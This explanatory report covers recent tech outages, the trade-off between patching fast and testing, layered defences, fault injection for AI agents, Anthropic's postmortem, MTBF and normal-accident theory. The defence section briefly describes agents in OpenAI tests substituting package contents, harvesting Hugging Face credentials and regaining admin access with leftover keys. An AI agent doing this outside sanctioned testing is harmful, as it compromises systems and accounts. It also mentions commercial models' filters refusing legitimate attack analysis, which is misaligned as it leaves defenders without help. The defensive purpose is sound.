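The explanations for JPMorgan Chase and Apple come from IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, and the one for the FAA comes from Inc. Russia.

Microsoft's account is the most detailed. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the fix, made for servers that handle network traffic, first went out in July, spread over several weeks, and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. On 12 November, an automatic switch sent extra traffic to these servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service, and the combination triggered the defect. As servers failed, their work moved to the others, and more than 80% eventually stopped responding. If a fifth of the servers had to carry the whole load, each would have five times its usual share.

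Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI". According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft's later report also ruled out an attack and the use of AI tools. Even if the July change was a security fix, it is a poor example of a rushed one, because its release was gradual and was followed by three months without incident.

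There is better evidence that companies were hurrying in general. In *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, Barmann (2026) cites Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying that AI was finding flaws so fast that the company had to release fixes immediately, without its usual careful testing. Barmann sees a pattern of patching behind most of the outages, but Nadella attributed Microsoft's outage to a dormant bug and an unlucky combination of events.

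Officials were also cautious about individual outages. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, saying patching sometimes caused short-term disruption. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that nothing so far indicated the outages were related. Inc. Russia reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found no public proof that fixes for AI-discovered flaws had caused all the outages.

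Making more software changes could cause more outages even if each change were made as carefully as before. Jane Fraser, the head of Citigroup, said that the volume of software changes had risen to five to ten times its usual level. Suppose a bank makes 100 changes a month, each with a 0.1% chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage that month is about 10%. With 1,000 changes, it is 63%. Each outage would still have an ordinary explanation, such as a bug or a bad update, so we can't rule out this effect from the causes listed above.

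The clearest case of security work interrupting services was on 21 October, when, according to IBTimes UK, organisations rushed to deal with serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to build websites. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told them to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline. Some interruptions of this kind are deliberate and may do less harm than the attacks they prevent.

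### Patching fast or patching late

Whether to hurry depends mostly on how likely an attack is before testing finishes. Suppose an untested patch has a 5% chance of stopping the shop's payments for half a day, which would cost €40,000. Three days of testing would cut the chance to 1%. A break-in through the unpatched flaw would cost €2 million. The expected costs are then:

| Chance of a break-in during the three days | Patch at once | Test first |
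|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | €2,000 | €600 |
| 0.08% | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| 1% | €2,000 | €20,400 |

Most flaws probably belong in the top row. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told The Business Times that people had publicly disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026 and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. The chance that someone uses a particular flaw against the shop within three days is usually much lower than that. Installing 100 low-risk patches immediately would cost the shop an expected €200,000, compared with €60,000 if it tested them first.

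But attackers target some flaws more than others. A flaw in a server that anyone can reach from the internet belongs in the bottom row once attackers are using it. Delaying that patch for three days to avoid an outage would add more risk than it removes.

If the shop could undo a bad patch in a few minutes, the failure might cost €1,000 instead of €40,000. Patching at once would then cost €50 on average, and testing first would be cheaper only if the chance of a break-in were below 0.002%. So the shop may gain more from undoing bad patches faster than from better predicting which flaws attackers will use.

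Microsoft's outage showed the limits of both testing and rolling back changes. Microsoft ran its load tests on machines with fewer processor cores, where the July defect was less likely to appear. Its normal rollback tools also couldn't quickly remove a change made months before.

If no patch exists yet, the shop can take the vulnerable component out of service. Replacing the fraud model with the fixed rule costs an extra €15,000 a day, or €45,000 for three days. On the figures above, this is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in over those days is more than 2.25%.

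### The order of defence

A company with limited money should begin with an inventory, because it can't patch software it doesn't know it has. When the Java flaw became public, CISA advised organisations to look for every copy of Java, including copies inside other companies' applications, and to update internet-facing servers first. The dependency map can serve as a starting point, but for security it should also show each component's version, which passwords and keys it holds, and whether outsiders can reach it.

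The next defense is to check where models, packages and training data came from and whether anyone has changed them since approval. This keeps out some attacks, but the checks have to continue after installation. During the July tests, agents replaced the contents behind a trusted name in OpenAI's package store. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program ran the substitute, but the substitute would have passed a check of the name alone.

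Least privilege means that people and ordinary programs should have permissions as narrow as an agent's. It is a precaution for when an attack gets past the first two defences. One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could change content on the site. Credentials that were read-only or expired after a day would have been less useful to it.

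Isolation limits how far an intruder can go with whatever access remains. The address restrictions on Hugging Face's main database had this effect. A package service shared by OpenAI's test environments undid much of the separation between them. The shop could keep the fraud model, the payment system and the training data on separate networks with separate passwords, and allow only the connections that the map shows are necessary.

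Recovery comes last because it deals with attacks that have already succeeded, but preparation has to start early. Removing an intruder's programs isn't enough if stolen keys still work. On 19 July, agents in a later OpenAI test found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. The tools for investigating an attack also have to be available. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, their safety filters blocked the requests, so it ran an open model on its own machines. It now advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one.

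## Testing containment before relying on the system

A rehearsal would probably have warned Hugging Face, before the attack, that commercial AI models would refuse to analyse the records. Fallbacks, alarms and circuit breakers can also let a company down when it first needs them, because they do nothing on an ordinary day and nobody notices if they have stopped working. A company can find out by causing small failures on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. The full test has six steps:

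1. State the largest harm the company will accept from one incident.
2. Inject each kind of failure: missing, late, malformed and plausibly wrong output.
3. Watch every dependent system on the map, including those several steps away.
4. Measure the time to detection and the time to recovery.
5. Work for a few hours without the model.
6. Repeat the test after every change.

### How long a fault may last

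After the change from euros to cents, the shop's fraud model wrongly flags 10,000 orders a day, or about 417 an hour. If the shop takes six hours to detect the fault and roll back the change, the model will wrongly flag 2,500 orders, compared with about 104 if the shop takes fifteen minutes.

The review team normally has room for 1,000 more orders a day, so up to 1,000 wrong flags cause no backlog. At 417 wrong flags an hour, this suggests a limit of 1,000 / 417 = 2.4 hours from the start of the fault until the flags return to normal. During an evening peak with twice as many orders, the limit is 72 minutes.

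An alarm set at 200 flags an hour would sound about 24 minutes after the change, leaving two hours to read it, work out what is wrong and switch to the fixed rule. But if it sounds at 2 am and nobody reads it until 8, the shop will have at least 2,500 wrong flags even though the alarm worked. Detection can also be a small part of an outage. In Cloudflare's, an automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but most services took another three hours to recover.

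Automatic refusals need their own limit because the payment system can wrongly turn customers away within seconds. The shop could cap them at 50 an hour and send any beyond that to a reviewer. During a real attack, some fraudulent payments would wait in the queue, but the cap would limit the harm to honest customers even when nobody is awake.

### Two ways to plan the tests

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. Engineers list each one, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do. Many teams also score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to test first. For the shop, the list might begin like this:

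| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud model stops answering | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Scores arrive ten minutes late | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| The order amount changes units | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |

The silent failure ranks highest even though it is the rarest. Multiplying the scores gives only a rough ranking, because the scores are judgements and an 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4.

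FMEA tends to miss accidents in which no component breaks. In the AWS outage, for example, health checks and load balancers each worked as designed but together removed working servers. Analysts who consider one failure at a time can also miss a cause shared by several failures.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead starts with how a system is controlled. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, developed it with John Thomas from an accident model she had proposed in the early 2000s. It suits machine learning because, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out, each AI can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

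The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states that could lead to a loss. For the shop, one loss is that honest customers can't buy, and one hazard is that the payment system acts on scores whose meaning has changed. The analysts then draw who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next they ask how each control action could be unsafe. The command to switch to the fixed rule could go wrong in four ways:

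- Nobody gives it while the model is faulty.
- Someone gives it while the rule is reading the same wrong amounts as the model.
- Someone gives it hours too late.
- Someone cancels it before the database team has corrected the field.

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. For example, an employee might cancel the rule too soon because the monitoring screen shows only that the model is running. Each scenario can become a test.

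*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found dangerous defects in a system. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, although such defects are easier to recognise in hindsight.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so it doesn't help much in choosing between two tests. It also depends on the drawing being complete. If the finance forecast is missing, nobody will ask how bad scores would affect it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adds that STPA was developed in fields where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft that could crash. People agree less about what is unsafe in AI. The shop's managers might disagree about whether refusing one honest customer in 200 is a loss or an ordinary cost.

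Neither method can predict how a model will respond to a strange input. If time is limited, the shop should probably apply STPA to refusing payments, its most harmful decision, and use FMEA to check the components involved.

### Injecting the failures

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the modern form of this practice to Netflix's Simian Army, which deliberately caused failures in the company's live systems. The shop can start more cautiously by testing on a copy of its systems with yesterday's orders replayed, then on 1% of live orders with someone ready to stop the test. It needs to label the affected orders so that they aren't used to train models, set credit limits or forecast finances.

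| Failure | What to inject | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No score | The payment system uses the fixed rule, and finance marks the day as unknown |
| Late | A delay of 30 seconds | The payment system stops waiting after two seconds |
| Malformed | A score of 47, or the word "high" | Every dependent system rejects it |
| Plausibly wrong | Order amounts multiplied by 100 | The flag alarm sounds, and someone switches to the fixed rule |

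The dependency map records what each system should do in these cases, so the test also checks the map. A system that nobody expected to react may be an undeclared consumer.

The bottom row deserves the most effort. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools of agents running on six language models. The agents worked on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others altered the content of a result but kept its form, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

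Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Even the lower figure is too high, because agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly. If they report problems at that rate whether or not there is a fault, they noticed about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the explicit errors. Kraishan could count only what the agents wrote, so faults they noticed but didn't mention were recorded as missed. The six models were also smaller or older than the best available in 2026.

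Telling two of the models to check every result barely changed how often they detected wrong values (59.6%, compared with 60.6% without the instruction). Models that reason at length before answering had a fault detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than similar models that don't. A program that compares the value with a second source is likely to be a better check than an instruction to the model.

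A monitor that counts finished tasks can miss serious damage too. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose tools used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Even under faults, agents completed 91% of runs with the larger of two models and 96% with the smaller, but a judge model's average score for task performance fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most of the faults were errors that never went away, so some tasks may have been impossible. A good test therefore checks whether an agent reports that it can't finish such a task.

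Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 public software projects. About 91% of the faults were permanent, 8% were intermittent, and under 1% occurred once. As they acknowledge, people are more likely to report a fault that persists, so intermittent faults are probably more common than 8%. The shop should inject some, because an intermittent fault can look like an attack or a recovery, as Cloudflare's engineers found.

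Where a fault occurs also matters. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times and disrupted messages between them in 15,882 of those runs. Of the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure, but the share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. Flat teams still completed 53% of tasks under faults, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. The flat teams did better mainly when an agent could get the missing evidence by another route. Rearranging the agents fixed 19% to 27% of the failures in a matched set, while changing the language model fixed less than 5%. A company that reorganises its agents therefore has to test them again, even if it keeps the same model.

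These experiments also suggest some precautions for reading a result:

- **Check that the fault happened.** Kraishan removed or altered particular tools, but agents called the affected tool in only 71% to 74% of those trials. A system that never met the fault hasn't passed the test.
- **Repeat the test without a fault.** Two fault-free runs by the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. With one clean run as the standard, three of the four faults would have looked harmful when they made no clear difference. Only a missing tool clearly did, cutting the figure to 39.9%.
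- **Choose the fault rate per step.** *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults this way. At 10% per step, a task with seven steps has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, of meeting at least one.

### Rehearsing and repeating

For each injected fault, the shop should record when the fault began, when someone noticed it, when the harm stopped and when everything was back to normal. The last two can be days apart, because switching to the fixed rule stops new wrong flags but doesn't repair earlier damage.

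The next test is a rehearsal with the model turned off. This checks things that a simulated fault might not reach, such as whether the person on duty has the right password for the switch. At the earlier estimate of €625 an hour for running the fixed rule unnecessarily, four two-hour rehearsals a year would cost €5,000. It's sensible to announce the first and hold a later one at a weekend without warning. Each should end with the team turning the model back on, since an overload or a stale setting can make that step fail too.

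Repeating every test by hand after every change would take too long, but software can run the injections in the table above whenever the shop retrains the model, changes a data source or updates a dependent system. Full rehearsals can stay quarterly, with an extra one after a change of staff or fallback.

### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how silent failures degraded Claude's answers for weeks despite the company's regular tests. The servers kept responding, so users received worse answers instead of error messages.

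| Fault | Began | Effect | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August 2025 | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Fix on 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| A wrong setting corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| New code for choosing words exposed a compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the report gives both) | The most probable word sometimes disappeared from consideration | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

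The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Some users were affected more than others because, once one of their requests had gone to a wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

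Some arithmetic shows why an average score can miss this. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the drop in quality, so suppose that Sonnet 4 normally answers 80% of test questions correctly and that a wrong server cuts this to 60%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average falls by

0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. To detect the drop with reasonable confidence, engineers would need roughly 500,000 questions before the fault and as many after it. If they sent 100 questions to each type of server, they would expect about 80 correct answers from one and 60 from the other. Testing each type separately is far more sensitive than running a larger test that averages across all servers, as long as someone knows which types exist.

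Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks failed. Its evaluations didn't detect the problems users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations. The faults also overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's traffic change.

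The compiler bug is a good argument for retesting after repairs. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, which happened to hide the bug. In August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, they removed the workaround, and the bug began to affect answers. Their correction was reasonable and would have passed a test for the original problem.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It still asks users to report odd answers. The shop could likewise give reviewers and refused customers an easy way to report decisions that look wrong, and count those reports by hour, app version and type of order.

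### Can a model have a mean time between failures?

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average time a repairable machine works before it breaks down. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, propose using MTBF for AI and apply their approach to status data from providers such as OpenAI. MTBF works reasonably well for outages because a server is plainly up or down. But status data can't include failures the provider hasn't noticed, so in mid-August 2025 it would have missed Claude's routing fault.

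For wrong answers, the measure runs into the problem that errors cluster. Suppose the fraud model misjudges 1% of orders, but most of its errors concern gift cards:

| | Orders a day | Errors | Orders per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards | 2,000 | 800 | 2.5 |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 196 | 500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 996 | 100 |

No type of order has an error rate close to the average. If a holiday promotion raises gift-card orders to 10,000 and the total stays the same, the model makes about 4,180 errors a day, or one in every 24 orders. Its measured reliability falls by three quarters, although its error rate on each type of order hasn't changed.

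Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, suggests recording failure probabilities separately for each range of inputs and treating AI as a dependent failure mode. This suits models better, but it needs a lot of data. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so thirty perfect results on gift cards are compatible with an error rate of 10%.

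Frequent updates cause a similar difficulty. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once every 30 days on average, engineers need about 90 days without a failure, assuming a constant failure rate. A model that the shop retrains weekly never runs that long unchanged. Mishra and colleagues note that new versions and drifting data make AI age differently from a machine. They call for continuous monitoring, but evidence about last month's version may not apply to this month's.

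The shop also has to decide what to measure. Engineers usually check software against a specification, but in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out that a learned model's specification is only implicit in its data. They also argue that a model will perform worse in use than in tests, because no dataset covers everything that can happen. The shop can still use MTBF for its servers, but error rates by type of order and the cost of the worst hour are more informative for the model's decisions.

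### Are some accidents inevitable?

Fault injection tests only the failures that somebody has imagined. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that this limit is unavoidable in certain systems. If a system is complex, small failures can combine in ways that its designers didn't foresee and its operators can't understand at the time. If it is also tightly coupled, the combined failure spreads before the operators work out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

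Perrow doubted that better management could remove the problem. A tightly coupled system needs central control and exact procedures because there is no time to improvise, but if it is also complex, it needs people on the spot who can depart from procedure when something unexpected happens. He thought an organisation couldn't fully do both. Safety devices also add parts and connections, which can interact in new ways. The AWS outage, which began when two redundant programs clashed, is a good example.

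Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. These high-reliability organisations trained constantly, kept backup staff and equipment, and encouraged people to report their own mistakes. They could also change how they made decisions. On a carrier, routine work follows a strict hierarchy, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and a junior sailor can stop a landing.

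Critics of this research answered that a good safety record doesn't rule out a disaster. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, and found a history of close calls.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. If a system has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is

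1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Excellent management might cut the chance of an accident to 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years. This would support both the Berkeley researchers' claim that organisation makes a large difference and Perrow's claim that the risk never reaches zero. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how bad the accident would be.

Perrow's argument is a reason to consider the worst outcome before deploying a model. He recommended abandoning technologies whose accidents could be catastrophic, such as nuclear power, if the alternatives were tolerable. If a model's owners couldn't accept its worst failure, a low estimated probability of that failure isn't a good enough reason to deploy the model. They would have to loosen the connections first, for example by requiring a person's approval, or leave the model out. The shop's worst failure is expensive but mostly reversible, and the shop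 can loosen the connection cheaply by capping refusals.

Research on high-reliability organisations focuses on the operator instead. A system that a well-staffed hospital can run safely might be unsafe in one with no time for rehearsals. Aircraft carrier crews become reliable partly by practising the same operations thousands of times, but most companies that use AI keep replacing the equipment, and a team whose model changes every week has less chance to learn how it fails. The shop shouldn't assume it has this kind of reliability unless its drills show it.

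Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply Perrow's concern to AI in power, transport and other essential services. They recommend giving AI different amounts of freedom for different jobs. A system could balance electrical loads by itself, because people can't act within milliseconds, but would need approval before restoring service after a failure. In a crisis, people would set its goals and limits. They support this with argument rather than trials, and their case is weakest for load balancing. Human approval can't loosen tight coupling when it is physical, as in a power grid, so the automatic protection has to be good enough on its own.

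### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for "high-risk" systems. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interactions with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data. If the system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its inputs.

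The article sets no minimum accuracy or maximum recovery time. It leaves the measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions among the evidence a company should have. Fault-injection results would fit this description.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

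| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The transitional rule leaves unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

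The shop's credit-limit model would probably count as credit assessment. Its fraud model probably wouldn't, because the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. But the credit-limit model uses the fraud scores, and Article 15 requires resilience to faults in other systems. The shop would therefore have to test what bad fraud scores do to credit limits, even if the fraud model itself is exempt.

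Financial companies already have stricter duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, insurers, payment companies and others, whether or not their software uses AI. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. They must also report major incidents, keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function. Companies that regulators select must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. An ordinary online shop isn't covered, but if it sold its fraud scores to a bank, the bank would have to add the contract to its register. If the scores supported a critical function, the bank would also have to plan how to operate without them.
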